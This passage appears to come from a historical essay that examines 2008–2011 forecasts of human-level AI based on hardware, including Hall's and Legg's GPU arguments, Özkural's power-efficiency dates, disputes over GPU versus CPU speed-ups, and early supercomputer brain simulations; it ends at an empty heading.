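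Hall treated Moravec's estimate of 100 teraops for the whole brain as an upper bound. He had three quibbles with scaling up from the retina: evolution had probably optimised the retina heavily for its task, the retina does not learn, and, unlike the brain, it does not consist mainly of bundles of wiring. He felt "relatively comfortable knocking off a factor of ten", which gave a range of 10 to 100 teraops. The first and third quibbles support a lower figure, since they suggest that a gram of brain computes less than a gram of retina. The second supports a higher figure, because a brain that learns may have to compute more.

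For the price, Hall took NVIDIA's Tesla GPUs at about $2,500 per teraop:

10 to 100 teraops × $2,500 per teraop = $25,000 to $250,000

That was "in the range of cars to houses". The price of $2,500 per teraflop matches that of NVIDIA's deskside machine. The 31.6 teraflops of a Moravec HEPP would then cost $79,000, about ten times as much as the 16 cards. The $2,500 pays for a working system with memory, disks and communications, while the $500 buys only a bare card. A factor of ten is four years at Hall's rate, so the choice of price mattered about as much as many of the arguments over neuroscience.

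Hall expected the hardware to cost "a few hundred, or at most a few thousand" dollars by 2020. A gain of 2.5 powers of ten per decade would have cut the price further, to between $45 and $445, so he seems to have assumed slower progress, close to a doubling every 18 months. In *Early Retirement* he had used a faster rate than either, at which a million-dollar AI in 2020 would cost $1,000 by 2030 and one dollar by 2040. Closing a gap of five powers of ten would take 25 years at the slowest of these rates and 17 at the fastest.

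Hall estimated a price to find out whether there would be a hardware overhang. AI might arrive slowly, as Moore's law allowed, or someone might find the "secret sauce" when brain-scale computing was already cheap. He thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 was "probably a good upper bound" for the software, and expected it sooner. He thought programmers could already make a machine do most of the things people do, with enough effort on each. Learning to form and use new concepts was much harder, and he believed the brain needed its extravagant computing power for this. He therefore expected two kinds of AI in the 2020s, a cheap kind for particular jobs such as driving and housework, and a more expensive kind that could learn and innovate.

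### Whether the cards could work together

Sixteen graphics cards equal one brain only if the work can be divided among them. Hall took this up in a second post, *HEPP: serial or parallel?*, which the Foresight Institute's newsletter of 28 May 2009 carried alongside the first. The relevant rule is Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a program has to run one step after another, and n processors share the rest, then:

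speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 5% of a program must run serially, a thousand processors make it about 20 times faster, and a million do hardly any better. So a GPU's hundreds of arithmetic units add little if intelligence is largely serial, but if it is parallel, Hall wrote, "the hardware for AI is basically here".

Hall gave several reasons to think AI is a parallel problem. The brain has huge numbers of slow neurons active at once. Researchers at the Neurosciences Institute who worked on brain-like AI were looking for people to program GPUs. Vision takes up a large part of the brain and resembles the graphics work that GPUs do. More conventional AI relied on search and statistics, which programmers can also split up. Hall closed his Foresight Institute post with "the hardware is here: let's get to work on the software", siding with Minsky in spirit, though not on the numbers.

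These are good reasons to think that much of the work is parallel. But under Amdahl's law the possible speedup depends on the part that must run serially, and nobody could say how large that part was for a program that did not exist. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain cannot be running a long chain of steps in the time it takes to recognise a face. This shows that a highly parallel design is possible, but not that the algorithms AI researchers had in 2009 were highly parallel.

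Hall forecast AI itself separately from the hardware. In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, at the end of 2008, he expected "the loop to close in AI sometime in the next decade", by which he meant a system able to improve itself. The essay contains no hardware figures. He argued from the history of the field, saying that funders had pushed researchers towards applications in the 1970s and 1980s and that interest was now returning to machines that learn. In early 2009, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4*, he guessed that the "secret trick" of AI would be found within ten years and that robots of the 2020s would learn new tasks the way people do, and he called this "blatantly a speculation". He thought cheaper computers would help by letting more people experiment. When graphics cards turned out better than he had expected, he revised his date for the hardware but gave no new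 date for AI.

### Legg's graph and Legg's date

Shane Legg's *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* of December 2009 began with a graph Legg had drawn of the fastest supercomputer's score over 50 years on LINPACK, the linear algebra test behind the TOP500 ranking. The first two points after 2010 represented machines that engineers had already partly built. A third, in grey because it was more speculative, represented an exaflop machine that IBM was discussing for 2019. Legg used the trend to predict about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020, and about 10^20 before 2030 "even if things slow down a bit".

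The figures allow for that slowdown. Getting from Jaguar's speed to 10^18 required 9.2 doublings in ten or eleven years, or one every 13 to 14 months. The next factor of 100, in the 2020s, required a doubling only every 18 months. Legg could also point out that growth had continued after people told him, in 1990 and again in 2000, that it could not last another decade.

Legg had seen a figure of around 10^13 FLOPS for a desktop PC with two high-end graphics cards. This was the speed for multiplying matrices in single precision, an operation that suits GPUs unusually well and that neural networks use heavily. At 5 teraflops, each card was nearly twice as fast as the peak of the AMD chip in Fatahalian's lecture, so each presumably carried two chips. Legg also mentioned a report of hundredfold speed-ups in training one type of neural network, but he did not multiply the two figures.

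In the post, Legg concluded that computer power was unlikely to be the issue any more, but he gave no estimate of the brain's computation. The two-card PC had a tenth of Moravec's estimate of 10^14 and a thousandth of the 10^16 that Hall attributed to Kurzweil, so a 2009 desktop was enough only on very low estimates. Jaguar was already above 10^15. An exaflop machine would meet every estimate up to Sandberg and Bostrom's printed figure for spiking neurons, and would fall short only if a program had to copy the electrical state inside each cell. Legg's conclusion was therefore fairly safe for the best machines of 2020, but much less so for a 2009 desktop.

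Legg had been more explicit about the timing in a London talk on Halloween 2009, which Wood (2009) described two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. On his last slide, Legg assumed that in the early 2020s petaflop desktop computers would be common, researchers would have powerful algorithms of the kind known in 2009 as deep belief networks (neural networks with many layers), and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then build brain-like AGI designs, and the most promising would get time on exaflop supercomputers. The nightmare was that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

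Wood called the hardware assumption "a fairly modest extrapolation", and the arithmetic supports this, since going from 10^13 to 10^15 takes ten years at 18 months per doubling. Legg spent nearly the whole talk on the other two assumptions. He described a program called MC-AIXI, which had learned by itself to play noughts and crosses and simple computer games such as Pac-Man, and was then learning draughts. He also said that neuroscientists he had asked expected to understand the brain's reward learning well before 2020.

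In the December post he was more cautious about the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He doubted that neuroscientists studying it would help AGI projects much for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce something able to "fill the role of cortex" within ten years.

Legg forecast that roughly human-level AGI would most likely arrive in 2025, with an expected date of 2028 and a 90% probability of arrival between 2018 and 2036. The expected date is later because he gave substantial weight to the 2030s. He said he had not grown more pessimistic over the year and had only written his beliefs down more systematically. He had been predicting 2025 for the previous ten years, while the fastest supercomputer became several hundred times faster and programmable GPUs appeared. His unchanged forecast makes sense if he had expected the hardware all along, and it means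 that GPUs were not his reason for thinking AGI was near.

### Shulman's objection

In the comments, Carl Shulman, who wrote about the risks of advanced AI, questioned whether Legg's range was too narrow. He doubted that most people of comparable ability and knowledge would give dates so close together. If they did not, Legg would need a good explanation of why they had reached different conclusions to be 90% sure of his range.

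Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about how it might help in designing an AGI, and thought about the exponential growth of computing. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted there was "quite likely a selection bias here". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum as a counterexample. Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with a strong background in AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly with the estimates, especially the 90%. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right". He thought Tenenbaum's field was unlikely to help much with AGI and found its papers "shaky and speculative", but when Shulman pressed him, he said he had not had much exposure to it.

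Shulman made the stronger argument. Legg's qualified group consisted of people who already believed that neuroscience would guide AGI design and that computing power would keep growing exponentially. Those beliefs lead to early dates, so the group's agreement is weak evidence that the beliefs are right. The range also left only a 10% probability for every other outcome, including AGI arriving in 2050 or never. These criticisms do not affect the extrapolation of LINPACK scores, which Shulman did not dispute. He objected to the step from algorithms to a date, which more computing power could not have justified.

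### Arel's ten years

Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee offered a still shorter timescale at the Singularity Summit in October 2009. According to a sceptical correspondent reporting live for The New Atlantis (2009), Arel asked how many in the audience thought AGI was achievable within ten years. About a fifth raised their hands, which surprised him at an event of that kind, and he set out to persuade the rest.

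The correspondent recorded little about hardware from Arel's talk, despite its title, *Technological Convergence Leading to Artificial General Intelligence*. Arel described a system of his own that imitated the cortex without simulating it. It looked for regularities in its input, discarded most of the rest, and learned from rewards. Its parallel design was supposed to avoid the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay that arises because an ordinary computer keeps its data in one place and processes it in another. This claim about the design did not depend on an estimate of the brain's FLOPS. The main result Arel showed was that the program could tell smiling faces from frowning ones after seeing examples.

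The correspondent recognised this as the sort of learning from right and wrong answers that programs had done since the 1960s, and saw no evidence that AGI was around the corner. When someone asked how many resources society should devote to AGI, Arel answered "lots". The correspondent was unsympathetic and took notes live, so the notes may well omit something, possibly a few slides on processor speeds, but the argument they record did not depend on GPUs.

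### Forecasts from performance per watt

Another calculation used electricity instead of dollars. In a 2011 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How fast does power-efficiency improve for GPU's?*, a user signing as "Eray" asked when a GPU would match the brain's 5 teraflops per watt, and mentioned having already put the answer in a paper. The paper is by Eray Özkural, a computer engineer at Bilkent University in Ankara. Özkural's *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) used the same figures and reached the same year.

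The target comes from dividing 100 teraflops, which is Moravec's estimate in round numbers, by the brain's 20 watts. The starting point was NVIDIA's GTX 580, a graphics card that delivered about 1.5 teraflops for 250 watts, or 6 gigaflops per watt. The gap is a factor of 833. Eray first suggested that efficiency might double every year. Another member of the forum pointed to an NVIDIA roadmap that implied 85% a year, and suspected that NVIDIA had understated its current chips to make the future ones look better. The formula for the wait is then:

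years to wait = log(833) ÷ log(1.85) = 10.9

Özkural rounded this up to 12 and gave the year 2023. The paper also gives a second date, 2026, based on research by Jonathan Koomey and colleagues, who found that the energy efficiency of computers in general doubled about every 18 months.

Özkural tied these dates to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's "infinity point", when human-level AIs join the scientific community and progress speeds up enormously. The argument was meant as a fallback in case AI researchers failed to find the right algorithms. Neuroscientists might still succeed in copying brains, and from 2023 a copied brain would run on less power than a living one. According to the forum post, people would make several copies of themselves to work on a problem, because copies would be cheaper to run than a person.

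At 6 gigaflops per watt, 100 teraflops took about 17 kilowatts in 2011. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $1.70 an hour, well below the wage of anyone paid to solve intellectual problems, so there was little reason to economise on electricity. If Moravec's estimate was right and a suitable program had existed, it would have been worth running at once, without waiting for the 833-fold improvement needed to match the brain's energy efficiency. That efficiency matters much more for a battery-powered robot than for a machine that plugs into the wall.

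Özkural's starting figure of 6 gigaflops per watt was also generous. In a lecture in Melbourne in March 2011, covered by iTnews in *New hardware to enable a computational brain*, the Salk Institute neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski made a similar comparison between the brain's 20 watts and the four megawatts that the supercomputer Tianhe-1A drew to reach 2.57 petaflops. Tianhe-1A therefore delivered 0.64 gigaflops per watt, about a tenth of Özkural's figure, although it got much of its speed from GPUs. Özkural used one card's peak performance in single precision, while Tianhe-1A's score was sustained performance in double precision and its power figure also included processors, memory and network.

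Kwabena Boahen, a Stanford computer scientist who was designing chips that imitate neurons, gave an even higher estimate. According to Popular Science's *How Much Power Does The Human Brain Require To Operate?* (2009), he thought a processor as smart as the brain would need at least 10 megawatts. The table shows how long it would take to get from each starting figure to 20 watts.

| Starting point | Power for one brain-equivalent | 20 watts at 85% a year | 20 watts at 18 months per doubling |
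|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580, peak (2011) | 17 kilowatts | 2022 | 2026 |
| Tianhe-1A, sustained (2010) | 156 kilowatts | 2025 | 2030 |
| Boahen's estimate (2009) | 10 megawatts | 2031 | 2038 |

The first two rows assume Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations per second. Assuming 10^16 instead makes their dates seven and a half years later in one column and ten years later in the other. Both growth rates also proved too high for supercomputers. According to HiPEAC, a European network of computing researchers, supercomputers' energy efficiency rose about 300-fold between 2005 and 2025.

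There was already a reason to doubt these forecasts in 2011. An arithmetic operation takes trivial energy compared with moving its data (IEEE Spectrum, 2011). A typical operation takes in two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, so nearly 200 bits have to be moved, sometimes from one rack to another. Improving the arithmetic units does not reduce the energy needed to move data.

Legg was more hopeful about power use. When a commenter on the 2009 post argued that something must be wrong with existing hardware if the brain could run on 30 watts, Legg answered that the energy a processor uses rises with the square of its clock frequency. A core running at a tenth of the speed uses a hundredth of the power, so 100 slow cores can do ten times the work of one fast core on the same electricity, provided the task divides finely enough. GPUs were a step in this direction, and the brain, whose neurons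 fire at most hundreds of times a second, had gone many orders of magnitude further.

### Bees, students and raw speed

In his lecture, Sejnowski also compared Tianhe-1A with a honeybee, which has fewer than a million neurons yet finds food, travels long distances and communicates with its colony. He said the supercomputer could not see or fly as well as the bee. He concluded that engineers needed cheaper and more parallel hardware, because nobody could afford to run learning algorithms on supercomputers.

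His example is at least as good evidence that Tianhe-1A lacked a program for seeing. In a Slashdot discussion of the lecture, under schliz (2011), *New Hardware Needed For Future Computational Brain*, a commenter called mangu calculated that a bee's brain would require about 100 gigaflops, based on a million neurons with a thousand synapses each, firing 100 times a second. Tianhe-1A had 25,000 times that speed, and 26 times Moravec's estimate for a human being. If either figure is anywhere near right, lack of speed cannot explain why the machine was worse than a bee at seeing. Several replies on NVIDIA's forum also objected that Özkural's forecast neglected software. One pointed out that a simulated newborn would be useless for intellectual work, and that a real one needs years of contact with the world before it can solve anything.

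In Özkural's paper, a program that searched for short solutions to six simple problems, such as computing a fourth power, took 245 seconds on a computer running at half a teraflop. Özkural scaled this to 100 teraflops, which the paper calls "human-level processing speed", and got 1.25 seconds, arguably better than most students. The scaling assumes that the search would run 200 times faster on a computer 200 times as powerful, and the time students need for an exercise is a poor guide to how they would cope with a hard problem. Without reusing what it had learned from earlier problems, the program took 7,150 seconds. Reuse therefore made it 29 times faster on the same computer, equivalent to about seven years of hardware progress at 18 months per doubling.

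### Which dates depended on hardware

These forecasts differ in whether a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computation would change the predicted date for AI.

| Author | Hardware sufficient | Human-level AI | Effect of a tenfold higher brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 2028 to 2038 | by 2040 | 5 to 7.5 years later |
| Özkural | 2023 or 2026 | possible from then on, by copying brains | 4 to 5 years later |
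| Hall | 2009, for the price of a car or a house | 2020s | little or none |
| Legg | no longer the main issue in 2009 | 2025 to 2028 | little or none |
| Arel | no figure reported | by about 2019 | none |

Only Moravec and Özkural derived a date for AI from a date for hardware, and neither expected it within a few years. Moravec allowed 20 or 30 years for the hardware, counting from 2008, when Scientific American first printed *Rise of the Robots*. In that article, he called it an assumption that greater computer power would eventually lead to human-level abilities. If the assumption was wrong, he wrote, people would one day find particular human or animal skills that robots could not master even with enough computing power for a whole brain. He saw no evidence yet of such a skill. Özkural's date also depended on neuroscientists being able to scan a brain and model it correctly by the 2020s.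 Someone on the forum replied that this was unlikely because "Progress in biology is extremely slow."

Hall and Legg drew the weaker conclusion that hardware was no longer the obstacle, and based their dates on their expectations for algorithms. That conclusion was much older than GPUs. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, considered existing computers sufficient for human-level AI at a time when researchers had been stuck at 1 MIPS for 20 years. McCarthy thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Hall and Legg gave hardware a somewhat larger role, since they expected cheap computing to help people find the algorithms, but neither tried to calculate how much it would help.

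## Measured speed-ups from GPUs

In 2009, Hall calculated the price of a brain-equivalent computer using the peak speed of a graphics card. Researchers at the time who tested real programs on such cards reported speed-ups of less than twofold to several hundredfold.

### CuParcone and the China-Brain Project

The group of Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher at Xiamen University in China, reported one of the highest figures. According to *CuParcone A High-Performance Evolvable Neural Network Model* (Chen, Gao and de Garis, 2010), a program for telling men's faces from women's ran 323 times faster on an NVIDIA Tesla "GPU supercomputer" than on a single-processor server. CuParcone was a GPU version of the group's earlier program, Parcone. Both evolve neural networks with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of networks on example images, keeps the best, changes their connections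 at random and repeats. A computer can score each network separately, so the work is easy to divide among a GPU's hundreds of arithmetic units.

CuParcone was faster than Parcone but no more accurate, and about as accurate as other published methods. Chen, Shi and de Garis (2010), in *GPU based Partially Connected Neural Evolutionary network*, tested it on 530 photographs, half of them of women, with faces turned up to 40 degrees to either side. It classified 90.84% correctly. Wen, Pan and colleagues, in *Graphic Processing Unit-Accelerated Neural Network Model for Biological Species Recognition*, later reported a similar speed-up at Xiamen, of 343 times over a serial CPU program, which carries out one step after another on a single core.

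The difference in hardware alone doesn't easily explain a 323-fold speed-up. NVIDIA's deskside Tesla machine, with four GPUs, had a peak speed about 36 times that of a good quad-core CPU. If the group used that machine, then even with all four GPUs at peak speed, the CPU program ran at no more than about a ninth of such a processor's peak. Parcone looked up each neuron's connections in a hash table, which is convenient when the connections keep changing but scatters the data around memory.

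The group built CuParcone for the China-Brain Project, which had about 20 people and 10.5 million yuan to build China's first "artificial brain" between 2008 and 2011. (China's national neuroscience programme of the same name, approved in 2016, is unrelated.) *The China-Brain Project*, a progress report by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues for the AGI-09 conference, describes a plan to evolve 10,000 to 50,000 small neural networks, each for one simple task such as recognising a particular face. "Brain architects" would then connect the networks by hand to control a waist-high walking robot.

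De Garis, Chen and Goertzel wanted to evolve each network in about a second, so that a robot that met an unfamiliar object could learn to recognise it on the spot. They originally planned to use FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure, but *The China Brain Project* (2011) described a Tesla machine doing the job in a few seconds. With a speed-up of 323, three seconds on the GPUs corresponds to about 16 minutes on the server, so the GPUs considerably expanded what the project could attempt.

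But the GPUs sped up learning. Running the finished brain took far less computing power, and the group estimated that an ordinary PC could update tens of thousands of networks, each with about 1,000 connections, 25 times a second. For 10,000 networks, this is 250 million connection updates per second, or 1/400,000 of Moravec's estimate for a human brain. The formula for the wait is based on how fast a finished program has to run, so a speed-up in evolving face detectors doesn't belong in it without further argument. De Garis and colleagues also had a much more modest goal than human-level AI. They hoped that a casual observer of the robot would feel that it "has a brain behind it".

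### Neural networks on graphics cards

An earlier claim of an "approximately 130-fold" speed-up comes from NVIDIA's *Evolved Machines* (2007), a marketing sheet about a company that simulated circuits of biologically realistic neurons. NVIDIA described the baseline only as "current-generation x86 microprocessors", so it is unclear whether the CPU program used one core or several, and how well it was tuned.

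According to the same sheet, simulating one neuron takes about 4 gigaflops. A brain of 10^11 neurons would therefore need 4 × 10^20 FLOPS, or 40,000 times the 10^16 in the invented example. At 18 months per doubling, the 130-fold speed-up brings the date forward by ten and a half years, but the more demanding neuron model pushes it back by 23. A forecaster who used the speed-up with a less demanding neuron model would be combining figures for two different programs.

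Two studies of more conventional neural networks described their measurements much better. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, the many-layered type that Legg mentioned in his London talk. They compared an NVIDIA GTX 280 card with a dual-core CPU, gave the CPU a highly optimised library for matrix arithmetic, and included the time taken to move data to and from the card. The GPU was 12.9 times faster for a network layer with about 600,000 parameters and 72.6 times faster for one with 45 million, where it processed a million training examples in 29 minutes instead of 35 hours.

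Most of the increase happened between layers of 4 million and 37 million parameters, where the speed-up rose from 16 to 68. The GPU took 7.5 times as long on the larger layer, slightly less than the increase in size, but the CPU took 31 times as long. If the CPU had taken the same time per parameter on both layers, the speed-up on the larger one would have been about 19. The well-known factor of 70 therefore came more from the CPU program slowing down on large networks than from the GPU speeding up.

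The same card gave smaller speed-ups on other kinds of learning. When each unit in the network took input from only a small patch of the image, the speed-up was about 10-fold, because the computation involved many small matrices instead of a few large ones. For sparse coding, a method that describes each image with a few building blocks, the speed-up ranged from 5-fold to 15-fold, depending on how many blocks were used for each image.

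In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used a GTX 280 graphics card to train neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The card ran the training routines 40 times faster than the machine's 2.66 GHz quad-core CPU. Their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with 0.39% for the best previous result.

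Unlike CuParcone's speed-up, this one led to better accuracy. The network was of the simplest type, and the training method, back-propagation, was decades old. To keep the network from memorising the training set, the program slightly distorted every image in each round, so the network was hardly ever trained on the same image twice. The best network took 114.5 hours to train. Training it on the CPU would have taken about half a year, and few people would have tried it. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", which is close to what the hardware forecasters were hoping for. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) put the GPU's speed advantage at more than 50 times.

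The CPU baseline was weaker than in the deep belief network experiments. Cireşan and colleagues noted that the CPU's vector instructions, which do four operations at once, could speed up the program at most fourfold, and that dividing the work among several cores was not easy. If their CPU program used neither vector instructions nor multiple cores, a version that used both perfectly on four cores would have been 16 times faster, and the GPU's advantage would have shrunk from 40-fold to 2.5-fold. In practice, the CPU's gain would have been smaller.

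### Tuning both chips

In June 2010, *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel, reported that a GPU was on average 2.5 times faster than a CPU when the team optimised the programs for both chips. The team tested 14 short routines from fields such as finance, databases, physics and image processing. All of them apply similar operations to large amounts of data, which suits a GPU. The GPU was again a GTX 280, and the CPU was a Core i7-960 with four cores.

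The average hides a wide range. On a routine for detecting collisions between objects, the GPU was 14.9 times faster, because the program could use circuits that the card has for handling image textures. On sorting and on a physics solver, the CPU won. The figure of 2.5 is also a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a single high result, and the ordinary average of the same measurements is about 3.6. Neither comes anywhere near 100. For several tasks, Lee and colleagues could compare their results with earlier claims:

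| Task | Earlier claim | Both chips tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow | 114 | 5 |
| Pricing of financial options | 50 | 1.8 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices (mostly zeros) | 50 | 1.9 |
| Fourier transform | 40 | 3 |
| Histogram | 40 | 1.8 |

Most of the difference came from work on the CPU programs. Using all four cores made most of them three to four times faster. Arranging the data to fit the processor's fast local memory made sorting and searching another three to five times faster, and vector instructions helped where the data was stored in order. Many earlier studies had compared a carefully written GPU program with a CPU program that lacked these optimizations.

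Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues at Georgia Tech reached a similar conclusion in *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, using longer and less regular scientific programs. One was the fast multipole method, which calculates the forces among large numbers of particles. Other researchers had reported that GPUs ran it 30 to 60 times faster than a single CPU core, and the Georgia Tech group got speed-ups in that range. The group then tuned the CPU program and ran it on all eight cores of a two-processor machine, which made it 55 times faster than the original, compared with 60 times faster on two GPUs.

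Two other methods were for solving large systems of equations. A GPU ran one about twice as fast as the two tuned processors did, and the other up to three times as fast as a single core. Vuduc and colleagues judged that adding a GPU was like adding one or two more CPUs. They acknowledged that they had tested a narrow set of programs, that some results were partial, and that newer cards might do better.

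### The replies

Intel sold CPUs and had no competitive high-performance GPU, so it had an obvious interest in the result. HPCwire, a trade publication, reported that Intel had also helped fund the Georgia Tech work. It quoted Andy Keane of NVIDIA, who said he was delighted that Intel, a competitor, had announced that NVIDIA's chip was up to 14 times faster than its own. Keane listed ten programs whose users had reported speed-ups of 100 times or more, and he doubted that Intel had properly optimised the GPU code it tested.

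The complaint about the card's age was fairer. In *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms*, Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues noted that NVIDIA had released the card in June 2008, 16 months before Intel released the CPU. If GPU performance doubled every 18 months, correcting for this gap would raise the average speed-up from 2.5 to about 4.6.

In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, the blogger mrb substituted a newer AMD card with 4.4 times the peak speed. He calculated that it would be 11 times as fast as the CPU and, because it was cheaper, 16 times as fast per dollar. This assumes that programs speed up in proportion to a card's peak arithmetic rate, but Lee and colleagues had found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, limited several of their programs. The blogger was right, however, that a forecast based on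 a fixed budget needs a comparison per dollar, which Intel's study did not provide.

Keane also questioned whether Intel's CPU tuning was typical of real programs, according to HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*. Anderson and colleagues at Berkeley developed this point into the best defence of the large figures. A scientist with an old serial program wants to know how much faster it would run if rewritten for a GPU, and the answer may well be 10 to 100 times. That figure correctly describes what the scientist gains from the rewrite, and is misleading only when treated as a comparison of the GPU with the CPU. In the Berkeley group's speech recognition example, rewriting a program for a GPU made it 10.5 times faster than on one CPU core. Rewriting it for all four cores made it 3.4 times faster, so the GPU was about three times as fast as the whole CPU.

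Forecasters needed a comparison of chips because their formula starts from a PC's computing power, whether or not a particular scientist's old program uses it well.

### Why the figures differ

The choice of baseline alone can raise the speed-up from a factor of 9 to nearly 150. The table uses the peak speeds Lee and colleagues list for their two chips and varies only how the chips are used.

| How the programs use the chips | CPU, gigaflops | GPU, gigaflops | Ratio |
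|---|---|---|---|
| One CPU core, no vector instructions | 6.4 | 933 | 146 |
| Four cores, no vector instructions | 25.6 | 933 | 36 |
| Four cores with vector instructions | 102 | 933 | 9 |
| The same in double precision | 51 | 78 | 1.5 |

The GPU loses most of its advantage in the last row, partly because Lee and colleagues used double precision to price options. Neural networks work well in single precision, so AI researchers could run the GPU at its fastest.

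Moving data between the computer's main memory and the card can take longer than the calculation. Gregg and Hazelwood, in *Where is the Data?*, timed 11 routines on four GPUs and found that including the transfers often made a run 2 to 50 times longer. One card spent 67 milliseconds sorting a list of numbers and 175 milliseconds receiving it. On one image-filtering test, an older card finished before a much faster one because it had a better connection to main memory. Lee and colleagues left out transfers, so their 2.5-fold speed-up would be lower for a program that had to send its data back and forth.

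The time spent transferring data to a GPU matters less if the program then does a lot of work on that data. In an example by Vuduc and colleagues, a GPU multiplies a matrix about three times faster than the CPU, but preparing the matrix and sending it to the card takes so long that the program has to use it 105 times before the GPU saves time overall. Training a neural network easily meets this condition. Raina and colleagues kept the parameters on the card throughout training and sent new examples in large batches.

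The measured speed-up can also depend on the choice of task, even when the hardware stays the same. Anderson and colleagues cited an experiment in which changing the format of a sparse matrix made a multiplication 35 times faster on a single GPU. Authors are also more likely to write papers about programs that suit a GPU. Pennycook, Hammond and colleagues, at the universities of Warwick and Oxford, called published claims of speed-ups above 30,000-fold misleading. Taken at face value, a speed-up that large would equal 22 years of Moore's law.

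### Amdahl's law and the parallel brain

Even an accurate speed-up for one routine overstates the gain for the program that contains it, because Amdahl's law applies here too. With p for the fraction of the running time that benefits and s for the speed-up of that part, the law becomes:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the code that takes up 95% of a program's running time is made 100 times faster, the whole program runs about 17 times faster. Raising the factor of 100 to CuParcone's 323 increases the overall speed-up only to 19. For the whole program to run 50 times faster, the hundredfold gain has to apply to 99% of the running time.

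The China-Brain robot combined evolved networks with ordinary hand-written code and commercial software for controlling its motors. The 323-fold gain did not apply to the hand-written code or the commercial software.

If Hall was right that intelligence is highly parallel, p is close to 1. But s isn't necessarily large, because a CPU can also exploit parallelism, using several cores and vector instructions. All 14 of Intel's routines were highly parallel, yet the GPU ran them only 2.5 times as fast as the CPU on average. For the one search routine, the figure was 1.8. That routine looked up database entries, which is a different kind of search from choosing chess moves.

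Hall's estimate did not need a speed-up, but he assumed that a parallel program can run near the card's peak. The digit-recognition program of Cireşan and colleagues was thoroughly parallel, and updated up to 5 billion connection strengths per second. At roughly six operations per update, this is 30 gigaflops, or about 3% of the card's theoretical peak. At that efficiency, Hall's brain-equivalent machine would need about 500 cards instead of 16, and its price would rise from $8,000 to $250,000. Other programs used the hardware much better. Lee and colleagues reached 364 gigaflops on the same model of card when multiplying large matrices.

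### The invented example with measured factors

In the original example, a hundredfold speed-up and a cluster of 1,000 machines bring the wait down to zero. With Intel's average of 2.5 in place of 100, the cluster falls short of the brain's assumed 10^16 operations per second by a factor of 40:

10^16 ÷ (10^11 × 2.5 × 1,000) = 40

That is 5.3 doublings, so the wait rises from zero to about eight years. Other published figures give other answers:

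| Speed-up | Source | Baseline | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 323 | Chen and colleagues | single-processor server | none |
| 130 | NVIDIA | unspecified CPU | none |
| 72.6 | Raina and colleagues, largest layer | two cores, tuned library | 8 months |
| 40 | Cireşan and colleagues | quad-core CPU, little tuning | 2 years |
| 12.9 | Raina and colleagues, smallest layer | two cores, tuned library | 4.4 years |
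| 2.5 | Lee and colleagues, average | four cores, tuned | 8 years |

A forecaster can't really use the speed-ups in the upper rows, because the example's PC already has the speed of a quad-core CPU using every core and vector instruction. Multiplying that speed by 323 gives 3.2 × 10^13 operations per second, almost nine times the peak of NVIDIA's four-GPU machine. A speed-up measured against a slow program applies only to that program's speed. Based on peak speeds, one GTX 280 is at most about 9 times as fast as this PC, which leaves a wait of at least five years.

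Eight years is no more reliable as a forecast for AGI than zero, because collision detection and option pricing are not obviously better guides to intelligence than face recognition. The neural-network results would have been most relevant to somebody who already believed that AGI would be a very large neural network. Deep learning's later success on GPUs makes that belief look like a good guess, but in 2010 it was still a guess about software. A speed-up depends on the program, its data and the baseline chosen for comparison, so a forecaster cannot assume the same speed-up for a program that nobody has written.

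## Brain simulations on supercomputers

Between 2007 and 2013, teams used some of the world's fastest supercomputers to simulate networks on the scale of a rat's cortex, then a cat's and then, by number of synapses, a human brain. The programs ran as planned, but the networks reproduced none of the behavior of a rat, cat or person. The simulations had looked like better evidence about AGI than GPU speed-ups, because they were working programs that imitated a system that is certainly intelligent. GPU speed-ups gave forecasters little evidence because there was no AGI program on which to measure them.

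### PetaVision on Roadrunner

In June 2008, Los Alamos announced that PetaVision, a model of the visual system, had simulated more than a billion visual neurons on Roadrunner at 1.144 petaflops. The laboratory called human cognition a petaflop problem. By that estimate, Roadrunner, which IBM was about to deliver, had about the speed needed.

The synapse count gives the same figure if neurons spike once per second on average. If they spike 100 times per second, Roadrunner was about 100 times too slow. In either case, PetaVision modeled vision, not cognition.

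PetaVision also served to test the machine. According to the fact sheet Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner*, IBM gave the laboratory early access within a week of the first sustained petaflop, and staff began running PetaVision and two other scientific programs, which simulated plasmas and molecules, at IBM's plant in Poughkeepsie. PetaVision ran about 12% faster than the LINPACK test that had put Roadrunner at the top of the TOP500 list, so the model evidently suited the hardware. But for a vision model, as for a plasma simulation, a petaflop figure measures only the speed of the arithmetic, not whether the network recognises anything.

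### IBM's cat-scale cortex

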